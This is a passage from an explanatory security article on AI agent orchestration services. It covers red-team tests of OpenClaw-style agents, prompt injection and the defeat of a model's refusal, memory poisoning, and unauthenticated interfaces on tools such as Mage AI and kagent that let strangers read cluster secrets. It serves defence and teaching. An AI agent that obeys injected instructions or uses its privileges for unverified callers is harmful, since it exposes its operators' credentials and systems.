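*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) proposes basing such a service on the design of an operating system. In an operating system, an ordinary program can't read the disk directly. It makes a system call, and the kernel, the system's privileged core, checks whether the program's user may read the file. The paper treats the AI model as an untrusted user, the agent runtime as the kernel and tools as system calls. The runtime then has to keep its protections in place even if an attacker controls everything the model outputs.

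To see how far current software is from this, the researchers tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that works with its user's files, accounts and command line, and three similar agents. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers kept the recommended default settings where they could and tried 16 attacks, counting an attack as successful if it worked within three trials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw and 11 against NemoClaw. Seven succeeded against each of the other two, although four didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot. In all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data.

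Standard operating-system techniques worked where developers had applied them. NemoClaw's container stopped attackers from changing the agent's code or configuration and from collecting credentials. The choice of model also mattered, probably more than the researchers' summary suggests. Their main test used an open-weight Qwen model. Replacing it with GPT-5.5 and keeping the same prompts reduced successful attacks on OpenClaw from 16 to 5, but on IronClaw only from 7 to 6. A cautious model therefore helped most where the software around it was weakest. But a model's caution is not a dependable barrier, since a simple prompt injection overcame one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals.

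These results come from assistants that users run themselves. The researchers left out coding agents and attacks on web control interfaces, so the counts don't apply to LangChain or Solace.

Agents have no good equivalent to an operating system's ability to mark part of memory as data so that the processor won't execute anything stored there. A model receives its instructions and the web pages it reads as one stream of text, and Pirch and colleagues find no widely adopted way to make it distinguish between them. They recommend labelling untrusted text with its origin and checking tool calls outside the model.

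Operating systems don't solve the confused deputy problem either, as the Tymshare incident showed. A runtime that checks only the agent's permissions would have the same flaw, so it also needs to identify who the agent is acting for.

### What comes from the model and what from young software

Two of the differences arise because agents use a model. Text that an agent reads can redirect it, and nobody can list its steps in advance. Better engineering around the model won't remove either difference. An operator therefore has to assume that an agent will at some point follow a stranger's instruction, and set its permissions according to the damage it could do if that happens.

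Most of the other differences exist because agent software is young. Early Kubernetes, which involved no model, also lacked many of these checks. Some agent software already has the missing protections, such as Solace's role checks and Inspect's read-only sub-agent. Pirch and colleagues argue that combining the mechanisms already present in the four agents they tested would improve security without new research. They also attribute some of OpenClaw's failures to immature code. For example, OpenClaw's security audit looks for a function that runs text as code, but finds it only when the call is written in one way.

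Letting the model start sub-agents freely is also a design choice, since a runtime can check a call to `task` as it would any other tool call. Separate identities for sub-agents are feasible, as Kubernetes already issues a token for every pod, but they take more work than labelling each sub-agent. Sub-agents that share a process may be able to read each other's memory, so separate credentials protect little unless the service also isolates the sub-agents from each other. Not every gap exists because the software is new. LangChain restricts custom authentication to hosted and enterprise deployments, which is a commercial decision and may well remain after the software matures.

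Rehberger's finding involves both causes. Developers can move permission settings out of the agents' reach, as Nvidia did by building NemoClaw's configuration into the container image. But coding agents also read plain-language instructions in project files, and Rehberger notes that one agent can write to another's instruction files too. Agents must be able to read these files to be useful, and developers often want agents to help write them.

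## How does a request without a login become control of a cluster?

Rehberger's attacker had to place text where an agent would read it. If an orchestration service has no login, a stranger can skip that step and give it orders directly. The damage he can do depends on three conditions:

1. He can reach the control interface over the network.
2. The interface carries out requests without asking for a login.
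3. The service behind it has wide rights, such as cluster-admin.

When all three hold, a stranger who opens a web page can take control of the cluster without finding a bug or stealing a password. In May 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published several such cases, found in data from the company's cloud security product. They call a setup an "exploitable misconfiguration" if it combines public exposure with missing or weak authentication and authorization. They attribute these setups to users' choices, which fits some of their cases, but in the worst one the settings came from the standard installation.

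### The anonymous caller in the example cluster

Suppose the example company's orchestration service has the cluster-admin role, and its control interface has a public address and no login. A stranger finds the interface and uses it to request every secret in the cluster.

1. The service accepts his request, just as it would accept the billing developer's.
2. It sends a request of its own to the Kubernetes API server, together with its service account's token.
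3. The API server checks the token, which is genuine, and identifies the caller as the orchestration service.
4. The API server finds that cluster-admin permits this account to read secrets in every namespace, and returns them.

The stranger receives all 200 secrets. As with Tiller, the API server correctly checked a confused deputy, but nothing had checked the caller using it. The cluster's audit log records his request under the same account as the developer's.

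Like the RBAC Buster attacker, the stranger can also create an account with wide rights that will still work after the company adds a login. The rule against escalation won't stop him. He can start a privileged pod on any node and take over that machine. To recover, the company would have to replace all 200 secrets, some of them at outside providers, and search the cluster for accounts, roles and pods that don't belong there.

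A narrower role reduces these numbers. If the service's role covers only the `agents` namespace, the stranger can reach 20 secrets. Removing the service's permission to read secrets may not lower that number, because the service still has to create pods, and Kubernetes gives a new pod any secret in its namespace that the pod request names. If callers can choose what those pods run and which secrets they receive, they can still reach all 20.

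An anonymous caller can therefore do anything that both the interface and the service's own permissions allow. A page whose only button restarts one program would be fairly harmless even if the service had cluster-admin permissions. A command shell, or an agent that accepts any request in plain language, exposes nearly everything the service is permitted to do.

Tool servers can have the same weakness. Microsoft's researchers found MCP servers on the internet that let anyone use a company's ticketing system, personnel system or private code repositories. MCP supports authorization but doesn't enforce it. These servers also carried out every call under their own identity instead of that of the user or agent making the request.

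### Mage AI

Mage AI is an open-source platform for building and scheduling pipelines, which are series of steps that process data or run models. It does more than orchestrate agents, but it has the same relevant parts: a web page that accepts instructions, a program that carries them out, and a service account. Its official Helm chart installs it with one command.

According to Microsoft, this default installation met all three conditions. The chart created a load balancer that gave Mage AI an internet address, where visitors could open the web page on port 6789 without a login. The page could run shell commands (text commands that the machine carries out). The chart also gave Mage AI's service account roles that together amounted to cluster-admin. Kubernetes had placed that account's token in the pod, so a visitor could use it through the shell. In the example cluster, the visitor would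 have had all 200 secrets within minutes.

Each of these settings has an ordinary use. Data teams want to open the page from their laptops and run commands while debugging a pipeline, and some pipelines need to start pods. A developer who reviewed the settings one at a time could have found a reason for each and missed what they allowed together.

Microsoft found installations using these defaults and reports that attackers exploited them. It doesn't report how many there were or what the attackers did next. Microsoft sells the product that supplied the data, so it benefits from alarming findings. But Mage AI's developers changed the login default, and the insecure setting is listed as CVE-2025-2129 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

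The security company Aikido (2025) lists versions 0.7.90 to 0.9.77 as affected and 0.9.78 as fixed. It rates the risk as medium and describes exploitation as difficult, which is hard to reconcile with a public page that runs shell commands. The rating may cover only the Python package, which people also run on laptops that strangers can't reach, and not the public address and roles that the Helm chart added. An operator who relied on the rating could easily have put off the upgrade.

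Mage AI now requires a login by default, but the other two conditions may still hold. In June 2026, Mage's Helm guide gave the load balancer as the default. The guide doesn't cover the service account's roles, and Microsoft reports no change to them. A new installation may therefore depend entirely on its login for protection.

Mage's *Require user authentication*, which still described that login as optional in January 2026, explains that if Mage finds no owner account when it starts, it creates one with full permissions and default credentials. The page lists those credentials, so anyone who has read it can sign in as the owner unless the operator changes the password later or, in version 0.9.72 and after, sets different credentials in advance.

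### kagent

kagent usually lacks the public address. By default, kagent's chart gives its web page and its controller addresses that work only inside the cluster. OpenShift is an exception. There, the chart also creates a route, which gives the web page an address outside the cluster, and the company's network determines whether the internet can reach it. On other clusters, an operator has to publish the page deliberately, perhaps so that colleagues can use it without Kubernetes credentials.

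An operator who does so publishes a page with no login. The chart sets the authentication mode to `unsecure` and leaves the optional login proxy off. It also installs ten ready-made agents, including `k8s-agent`, which helps users operate the cluster. Even after Mori's change, kagent's tools have cluster-admin unless the operator chooses a narrower role.

A stranger who reaches this page can ask `k8s-agent` in plain English for the company's model provider key, without knowing how Kubernetes works. The model chooses a tool, the tool sends a request to the API server with the tool's own account token, and the agent writes the result into the chat. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated this with keys for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted model service. kagent stores such keys as Kubernetes secrets in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a password.

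Microsoft's researchers say an anonymous caller to an exposed kagent could also ask an agent to start privileged pods and use them to move from the cluster into the company's cloud account. The caller could take the credentials of other programs in the cluster, or add malicious agents and models to kagent itself. Microsoft reports specific attacks on Mage AI but not on kagent.

kagent's agents are confused deputies that are unusually easy to misuse. At Tymshare, a user could misdirect the compiler only by naming an output file. A caller can misdirect `k8s-agent` with any request he can put into words, as long as the agent's tools can carry it out. The model may refuse some requests, but a cluster administrator also has good reasons to read a secret or start a pod. Without a login, the model has no reliable information about who is asking, so if it refused these requests from strangers, it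 would have to refuse them from administrators too.

kagent's records might not identify the stranger either. A contributor to the project, lets-call-n-walk (2026), in *OIDC proxy auth*, describes how the default mode takes the user's name from a header, a line in the request that the caller fills in himself. If nobody has signed in, the web page falls back to the name `admin@kagent.dev`, according to *ui* (2026), a later proposed change to the page. kagent shows users only their own conversations, so a caller who gave a colleague's name could probably read hers.

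The contributor's proposal added an optional login, and kagent's chart now includes settings for one. A proxy in front of the web page sends each user to the company's sign-in service, then forwards the user's request with a signed token containing their name and groups. The proposal kept `unsecure` as the default and explicitly left out access control. If the example company turned on this login and added nothing else, the trainee could sign in with his own password and ask `k8s-agent` to delete the billing program.

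In the proposed design, kagent's controller doesn't verify the token's signature, because the proxy is supposed to have done so already. This is safe only if all requests from users pass through the proxy. The contributor therefore included network policies that block other routes, but the chart's list of settings had no entry for them in August 2026, so operators may have to write their own. Without such policies, a process in the research agent's pod could probably send the controller a forged token with an administrator's name in it.

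### AutoGen Studio

Microsoft's researchers also included one of the company's own products, AutoGen Studio, a web tool for building groups of agents with little code. Like kagent, it has no login by default and isn't public unless someone exposes it. Because it doesn't manage a cluster, the owner of an exposed copy mainly risks losing API keys and control over the agents' configurations.

The researchers show a publicly exposed copy that displayed its keys for AI services in plain text. Anyone who copies such a key can use the model from their own computer at the owner's expense. The key works until somebody revokes it, even after the owner closes the page.

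Changes to an agent's configuration can do more harm than a stolen key. Suppose the billing developer has built an agent that summarises customer complaints, and a stranger adds an instruction to send each complaint to an outside address. The next morning, she runs the agent on real complaints and sees the usual summaries. If her agents can also run code, the stranger may be able to run programs on her machine. AutoGen's developers encourage users to run such code in a container, which limits what it can reach.

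Microsoft calls AutoGen Studio a research prototype and acknowledges that it doesn't limit a model to the data the end user is permitted to see. Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* tells developers to build their own application for real use and add authentication to it. Microsoft's *Experimental Features* lists a login as experimental, and the operator has to write a configuration file to switch it on. Every part of the API except the sign-in pages then requires authentication.

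These warnings are clear, and it's reasonable to release a prototype without a finished login. But a prototype that works well tends to stay in use, and the colleague who later publishes it may never have read the documentation.

### Removing one condition at a time

Removing any one of the three conditions would protect the example company, but each change leaves different people able to misuse the service.

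| Change to the example service | Who can still misuse it | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone on the internet | All 200 secrets, new roles, new workloads anywhere |
| No public address | Any program in the cluster | The same |
| A login | Anyone with a valid or stolen login | The same |
| A role limited to `agents` | Anyone on the internet | 20 secrets, new workloads in `agents` |

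Restricting who can reach the interface may be enough on a laptop with a single user. Microsoft's DevUI, a web page for trying out agents, accepts connections only from its own machine by default and makes the login optional. The documentation's sample command for opening it to other users also turns on the login.

In a cluster, by contrast, every pod can normally reach an internal address. Agent Control Plane's *Dev Mode* describes a gateway for agents on Kubernetes that has no authentication or authorization when installed with default settings. Its developers chose this default so that newcomers could explore the software without setting up a sign-in service. As with Tiller, users outside the cluster must first authenticate to the API server, but programs inside it can connect without a credential.

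An internal address can also become public later. If an operator makes the page public for a colleague who works from home, the software will work as before and nothing will prompt the operator to add a login.

A login has to cover every way into the service. The developers of PraisonAI, another agent framework, changed its API servers to reject anonymous requests and, by default, to accept connections only from the machine they run on. Endor Labs, a security company, reported that another way of starting PraisonAI's agents still had no login check. An operator who had read about the fix could reasonably have believed their installation was protected.

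PraisonAI's official example server had the same problem. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, the server accepted connections from any network, required no token, and gave the model a calculator tool that ran its input as program code. The advisory rates the combination 9.8 out of 10 for severity, even though the attack doesn't depend on any Kubernetes role. Through the calculator, a stranger can get whatever access the server's process has.

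Narrowing the service's rights helps against every attacker in the table, but the company also has to consider every place where a credential works, not just the cluster that holds it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders took cloud and cluster credentials in July 2026. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, one credential shared across several clusters had administrator rights in two of them. If the example company ran five clusters like its first and used the same cluster-admin credential in all of them, a stranger who obtained it could read 1,000 secrets instead of 200.

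## How often are agent services left open, and how soon are they attacked?

Security companies have found more than 100,000 servers on the public internet running software that can orchestrate agents, but nobody has established how many of them would execute a stranger's commands. Attackers start looking for newly announced weaknesses within hours or days. Proof that they went on to do damage is much rarer, partly because outsiders can seldom see the damage.

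Published reports often blur five findings that need different evidence. Suppose the example company gives its control interface a public address.

1. The interface is exposed if a scanner can connect to it and recognise the software.
2. It is open if it carries out requests from people who haven't logged in.
3. A stranger probes it by sending a request to find out whether it is open.
4. He exploits it by using it for something, such as starting an agent or reading a secret.
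5. The company suffers damage when it loses something, such as a database password or the money for his model calls.

### Counts of exposed services

The largest count comes from Censys, which scans every public IPv4 address. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than in October 2025. Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, a workflow platform that its makers now also market for orchestrating AI. n8n stores the credentials it uses to reach other systems, so an attacker who breaks into it can reach those systems too.

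Censys could read the version number on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised. An n8n server counts as exposed even if it has a strict login.

VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 12,000 to 15,000 exposed installations of Flowise, a tool for building agents by dragging components together. *Why Production AI Agent Endpoints Need an API Gateway* (nate, 2026), which reports the count, says "many" had no authentication but gives no number. Attackers were already exploiting a Flowise flaw that let anyone run commands on a vulnerable server, but the count doesn't show how many installations had that flaw.

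*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests). Only 2% of them, about 735, had an HTTP login.

Censys counted 12,520 exposed MCP servers on 8,758 addresses in May 2026, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). Clients could connect to them without credentials. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains that the company's probe requested each server's tools and other resources but never ran anything, so some servers may still have required a token before running a tool. Even so, a stranger who can read a list of tools can use it to plan an attack.

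### Tests of whether a stranger gets in

A few researchers did test for open access. Intruder, a company that scans its customers' systems for weaknesses, drew a sample of just over 2 million hosts, with 1 million exposed services, from certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates issued to websites. Its researchers report in The Hacker News that they found more than 90 exposed agent-platform installations, in sectors including government and finance, where a visitor could reach the workflows, prompts and connections to other systems.

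One Flowise installation showed visitors a list of its stored credentials but hid the credentials' values. A stranger could still have used the tools connected to those credentials, which would make the installation a confused deputy. The researchers don't say how many agent platforms they examined, so the 90 installations can't be turned into a rate. Dividing 90 by the 1 million services would be wrong, because most of those services presumably had nothing to do with agents.

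The researchers measured a rate of open access for Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own machine. They sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that listed a model, and 31%, or about 1,600, answered. This is good evidence of open access to models, but the test didn't cover orchestration services.

Wiz tested a default in LiteLLM, an AI gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers and holds the keys for those providers. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways checked for an administrator's key but accepted an example key that anyone could look up. In Wiz's tests, that key led to the providers' keys and to access in the company's cloud account.

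Microsoft reports that 15% of remote MCP servers let callers reach sensitive internal data and operations without logging in. Of all the figures, this one comes closest to measuring possible harm, but it is also the hardest to check. Microsoft doesn't say how many servers it counted or how it distinguished sensitive tools from harmless ones. The data come from its cloud security product, so they probably describe that product's customers rather than the internet as a whole.

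### What a missing HTTP login shows

An HTTP login is a check that a web server makes before it returns anything. If a scanner gets a page instead of an error, that particular check is absent at that address.

The page might still be the application's own sign-in form, which strangers have to be able to see. An application may also leave its front page open but require a key for every request that does something, much as a default Kubernetes API server gives anonymous callers little beyond its version number. Mysterium VPN's 2% therefore doesn't mean that the other 98% were open. A scan could also count an open service as protected, since finding that a LiteLLM gateway required a key wouldn't have revealed that the example key worked.

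To learn whether a service is open, a researcher has to send it a request that it should refuse. For a model server, that can be a harmless prompt such as "Hello". On an orchestration service, a similar test might start an agent, spend the owner's money or change a file. Censys's researchers avoided that risk by running no tools. Outside researchers who take such care are therefore least able to test the services that could do the most harm.

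### Why the counts don't add up

The counts by Censys, VulnCheck, Intruder and Mysterium VPN may overlap, so adding them could count a single Flowise server four times. The counts also use different units. Censys counted 12,520 MCP servers at 8,758 addresses, and one company can own many addresses.

The number of exposed servers found can depend heavily on the counting method. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* describes a study by Censys and the security company SentinelOne that found about 175,000 exposed Ollama systems. But in Censys's July 2026 count, n8n had more than twice as many servers as any other product, so no other product had more than about 57,000. Censys may have left Ollama out of that count, or many owners may have closed their servers. One study may also have counted every address seen over several months, and the other only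 those online at one time.

Claims about trends have the same weakness. Intruder concludes that the problem is growing because its 31% for Ollama is higher than the 18% Cisco found in September 2025. That may be true, but the two companies drew separate samples, and differences between them could explain the whole increase. Censys's 63% rise is better evidence because one company made both counts, although it measures how much AI software is online, not how carelessly people run it.

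Nearly everyone who publishes these figures sells a product that the figures help promote. Censys and Intruder sell ways to find exposed systems, and Microsoft and Wiz sell cloud security. The blog post that relays VulnCheck's figure is from Zuplo, which sells API gateways, and it recommends buying one. Intruder's article in The Hacker News is a partner contribution. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and these companies are also the ones with the equipment to scan the internet. But a company that found few open services would have little reason to publish that, so the published figures probably lean towards the alarming.

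The Ollama count also weakens the case for blaming defaults. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the owners of those 175,000 systems must have changed the setting or used an installation in which someone else had. However, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* recommends putting a separate login in front of Ollama for outside access because its API has none, so an owner who opened Ollama to outside connections removed the only barrier.

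### How attackers find open services

Pillar Security, an AI security company, set up honeypots that imitated exposed AI services and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the attackers found their targets through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems. Attempts began within hours of a service appearing in the search results.

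One group tested the services it found, and a marketplace then sold access to models at 40% to 60% below the normal price while the services' owners paid the bills. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a group that was looking for MCP servers, which Pillar believed was a different group. Pillar interprets the searches as preparation for moving into companies' internal systems. The honeypots recorded the searches, but they don't show that the group broke into any company.

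The figure of 972 sessions a day measures interest rather than successful attacks on real companies, because the sessions were on a honeypot. The marketplace is stronger evidence of exploitation, because it was selling access to other people's services. An unannounced address would hardly protect the example company, because a search engine could list its control interface before anyone on the billing team had used it.

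### PraisonAI

PraisonAI, the agent framework whose example server exposed a calculator tool, also included an API server with authentication switched off in the code, so its login function approved every request. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) explains that, when started directly, the server accepted connections on all of its machine's networks. Anyone who could connect could list its agents or run the workflow the operator had configured.

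A stranger couldn't tell the agents what to do, because the server ignored the text of his message and ran the same workflow every time. If the example company had used this server to summarise customer complaints, he could have run the workflow a thousand times at the company's expense and perhaps read the summaries. If the workflow installed software, he could have started an installation but not chosen the program. The advisory accordingly rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10.

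Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, measured how soon someone looked for it, using Sysdig's network of sensors, which record such requests. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) gives this timeline for 11 May 2026, in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:56:16 | GitHub publishes the advisory |
| 17:32:50 | A scanner makes general requests, such as for files that often contain passwords |
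| 17:40:53 | The same address asks for pages specific to PraisonAI and other agent software |
| 17:40:55 | It requests the list of agents without a credential |

The last request came 3 hours, 44 minutes and 39 seconds after the advisory. The scanner made about 70 requests in roughly 50 seconds, did the same eight minutes later, and never sent a request to run the workflow. Clark thinks it was checking which servers were open so that other software could return to them. That's plausible, but we can't tell what the owner intended from a single scanner at one address.

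Press reports and databases made these requests sound more serious. The Hacker News (2026) described attackers attempting to exploit the flaw, and Clark writes of rapid exploitation. GCVE (2026), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, marks the flaw as exploited in an entry dated 14 May, based on a public report and with 70% confidence. Reading the list of agents does bypass the login, so "exploited" isn't strictly false, but an operator who saw it in a catalogue would probably imagine something worse than a request for a list.

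Clark also started counting late. GCVE's copy of the official record dates from 13:35 on 8 May, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted 39 minutes later that a demonstration of the attack was public. Sysdig recorded its first probe a little more than three days after that. Other scanners may have reached other servers sooner, since Sysdig could time only the requests that arrived at its own sensors. Either interval is short for a company that installs updates once a month.

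Operators who tried to patch promptly may have had no fix to install. The record named version 4.6.34 as the fix, but Clark found that the newest release in Python's public package index was still 4.6.33 when the advisory appeared. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) also lists 4.6.33 as the newest release on 16 May. Until the fix arrived, operators could close the port or switch to a newer server command that accepted only local connections by default.

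According to the same advisory, PraisonAI's deployment command also generated an API server with authentication off and no warning. The server accepted only local connections by default, but the sample configuration recommended accepting them from all networks. The developers fixed this only in version 4.6.40, so an operator who upgraded to 4.6.34 and then ran the command would still have created a server without authentication.

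Endor Labs reported that the fixes also missed at least one other way of starting PraisonAI's agents. GitLab's *GHSA-x8cv-xmq7-p8xp* (2026) describes a server of this kind that accepted requests with no token or an obviously wrong one. An operator who tested it with a valid token would have seen the request succeed and could have concluded that authentication was on.

### Ruflo

Ruflo runs groups of coding agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its standard installation included an MCP server that offered 233 tools without a login, and the configuration file exposed it on every network the machine was connected to. According to The Hacker News, the security company Noma found that a single request could run commands in the server's container.

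Having a terminal among the tools matters more than the number of tools. A stranger could use it to copy the company's keys for model providers and start agents that ran on those keys. The stranger could also read users' conversations and write false lessons into the memory that Ruflo's agents consult in later jobs. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates it 10.0, the highest possible score. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much it could achieve, not whether anyone has carried one out.

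Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix within 24 hours. The fix consisted largely of new defaults. The MCP server now accepts connections only from its own machine, the terminal tool has to pass a check on the server, and the conversation database requires a login. The speed of the fix suggests that the open defaults hadn't been technically necessary.

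The official record appeared on 9 July, more than a week after Ruflo's fix, so Ruflo's users had time to upgrade that PraisonAI's users may not have had. But operators who had copied the original configuration file into their own setup would have to change the copy too. Any instructions an attacker had already planted in the agents' memory would survive the upgrade, so Noma advises operators to inspect the memory, replace their keys and rebuild the containers.

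CISA marked the flaw as having no known exploitation, but it did so 72 minutes after the record appeared. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726* likewise reports no verified attacks. Both are weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Clark points out that on an open PraisonAI server, a stranger's successful request looks the same in the application's log as a legitimate one, and any service without a login has much the same problem. The evidence supports calling Ruflo dangerously open, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked it. The reports also give no number of exposed installations. Ruflo's 66,500 stars on GitHub count people who bookmarked the project, many of whom may never have run it.

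### Attacks on AI gateways and workflow services

The best evidence of exploitation with known consequences comes from three break-ins that Microsoft (2026) described in August. They affected LiteLLM, Kestra (a workflow orchestration service) and RAGFlow (which lets a model answer questions from a company's documents). These attackers probably got in through flaws in the software, unlike the attackers of Mage AI, who found no login at all. Microsoft separates what its security products recorded from what it infers about how the attackers got in.

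On the LiteLLM gateway, the attacker's program read the settings the gateway had received at startup. These included model providers' keys, LiteLLM's own master key, and the address and password of its database. The program sent them to the attacker's server, then used the database password to copy more keys. The attacker also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed other criminals' mining jobs, and added a login key for later access.

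Microsoft infers with high confidence that the attacker got in through the exposed gateway, probably by combining two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a function for testing MCP servers, and the other could let a caller bypass the login. An operator who had turned on authentication could therefore still have lost every key. According to Brandefense (2026), CISA also confirmed active exploitation of LiteLLM on 8 June, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz saw attacks too.

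An attacker first made a RAGFlow server fetch an address they had supplied, probably to test whether this would work. Several days later, they ran code on the server and changed the application to send them every provider key that a user entered. Microsoft has low confidence about which flaw they used to do this. An operator who noticed the first request would have had days to respond. After the break-in, any replacement keys entered into the altered application would also have gone to the attacker.

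Of the three, Kestra is the most similar to the orchestration service in the example cluster. Microsoft thinks the attacker bypassed the login and then created a workflow that ran shell commands, which is an ordinary use of Kestra. Kestra's container also had access to the control interface of Docker, the program that runs containers on a machine. The attacker could use this access to read the settings of other containers, where companies often keep passwords and cloud keys. The attacker installed mining software and later used Kestra itself to store the collected data.

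In all three cases, attackers ran their own code on a victim's system. Microsoft documents damage that includes keys copied from LiteLLM and computing power used for cryptocurrency mining on Kestra. It doesn't report the number of victims, any sums of money, or whether anyone used the stolen keys elsewhere. The victims might not know either, because a model provider bills the key's owner as usual for any request with a valid key.

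## How should callers, agents and tools prove who they are?

An API key proves only that the sender has it, so a model provider can't tell the key's owner from a thief. An orchestration service has the same problem with every person and program that connects to it, and an authentication method that works for someone using a browser may not work for a pod that runs for four minutes.

Developers can use existing methods to verify the identity of callers, agents and tools. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, observe that many vulnerabilities in agent systems belong to classes also found in earlier computing systems. The defences also date from those earlier systems, and an installer can choose among local-only connections, a generated secret, signed tokens, mutual TLS and identities issued by the platform.

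### Local connections and generated secrets

The simplest protection is to listen only on the loopback address, which programs on the same machine can reach but other machines can't. This requires no extra work from whoever installs the system, and Ruflo's maintainer included it in his fix. A successful connection shows that the request came from a program on the same machine, but not which program or who was using it.

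A connection from the loopback address is weak evidence of who the caller is. Several people may have accounts on the machine. If the operator puts a web proxy in front of the service, requests from the whole internet can arrive from that address. A browser is also a local program, and it runs code written by strangers. Relying on local connections is hardly an option in a cluster, because agents in other pods have to reach the service over the network.

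A service can instead generate a random secret when it first starts, show it to the person installing it, and reject every request that lacks it. That person only has to copy one line. Unlike Mage AI's published password or LiteLLM's example key, the secret is different in every installation. A secret with 128 random bits has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, so an attacker who tried a million a second would need about 5 × 10^24 years on average to guess it.

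A password that a person chooses is much weaker, especially if the software trusts local callers. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, protected its local control interface with a password but didn't limit guesses from the same machine, according to TechIntelPro's *Oasis Security Exposes OpenClaw AI Agent Hijack Flaw*. A script on a web page could therefore guess at high speed from the developer's browser. If the password were among the million most common and the script tried 100 a second, it would succeed in under three hours. Once a script had the password, OpenClaw registered it as a trusted device without anyone's approval. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* reports that OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours.

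Attackers usually get a generated secret from a leak. People paste secrets into chat messages and configuration files, and programs write them to logs. A generated secret works well for one person with a laptop but is a poor choice for a company with ten teams. As with a shared service account, when people share a secret, the log can't show which user did what, and the company can't lock out the trainee without giving the developer a new secret. *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists shared keys first among common problems. One leak exposes every agent that holds the key until somebody replaces each copy.

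### Tokens, certificates and workload identities

Most companies already have an identity provider, a service that logs employees in and issues signed tokens that identify them. When the developer opens the control interface, the orchestration service sends her browser to the identity provider, which checks her password and returns a token. The token proves that the company's provider recently authenticated her. Whoever installs the orchestration service has to register it with the provider and enter a few settings, which is reasonable for a company but too much for someone trying out the software for an afternoon.

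An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, including a thief. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) reduces this risk by tying the token to a private key, which the client uses to sign something new for each request. A thief who copies only the token can't produce those signatures. Another common failure is that a service skips some of the checks on the token, which is easy to do without noticing.

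With mutual TLS, the client and server both prove their identity when they connect. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, and normally only the server proves its identity. It presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular name, and shows that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same. The client never sends its private key, so the server receives nothing that a thief could reuse elsewhere.

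Mutual TLS takes more work because someone has to run a certificate authority, give every program a certificate, and replace each certificate before it expires, or connections will fail. If the encrypted connection ends at a proxy, the service behind it can verify only the proxy's identity and has to rely on the proxy to identify the original caller. Mutual TLS also usually identifies a program, not the person the program is working for.

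With workload identity, the platform that starts a program also issues its credential. Kubernetes does this when it places a token in each pod. SPIFFE is a standard that lets programs on different platforms verify each other's identities. It gives each program a name, such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/coding`, and a short-lived certificate or token that contains the name. In SPIRE, a common implementation, a helper on each machine uses the operating system or Kubernetes to identify the program requesting a credential. It issues the credential only if the program matches a description an administrator has registered.

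The installer has no secret to copy, so nobody can paste one into a chat. On a single Kubernetes cluster this adds almost no work, because Kubernetes issues the tokens anyway. With SPIRE, the company has to keep a server running, plus a helper on every machine.

These identities are only as reliable as the platform's control over who may start programs. That control is loose in Kubernetes, where anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can run them under any account in it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's short-lived identity to facts that a receiver can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model, and rechecking them at every critical operation. This would detect altered code, but not a coding agent that has read a poisoned web page, because reading the page doesn't change the agent's code or model.

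### Checking a signed token

Suppose the billing developer has signed in and her browser sends a token to the orchestration service. The token is probably a JSON Web Token (JWT), which has a header that names the signing method, a body of claims about her, and a signature. The body isn't encrypted, so anyone who holds the token can read it. It contains the address of the company's identity provider, her user name, the intended audience `agents-prod`, an expiry time 15 minutes away, and permission to run the research and coding agents. The service should check the token in five steps.

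1. **Signature.** This check shows that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these claims. With the common method RS256, the identity provider computes a padded hash *h* (a short fingerprint) of the header and body, and then the signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is secret. The service computes *s*^*e* mod *n* from the public numbers *e* and *n*, and compares the result with the hash it has calculated itself. If the trainee changes the user name in his token to hers, the two no longer match. The service should fix the signing method in its own settings, because an attacker who forges a token also writes its header and could name a weaker method there.
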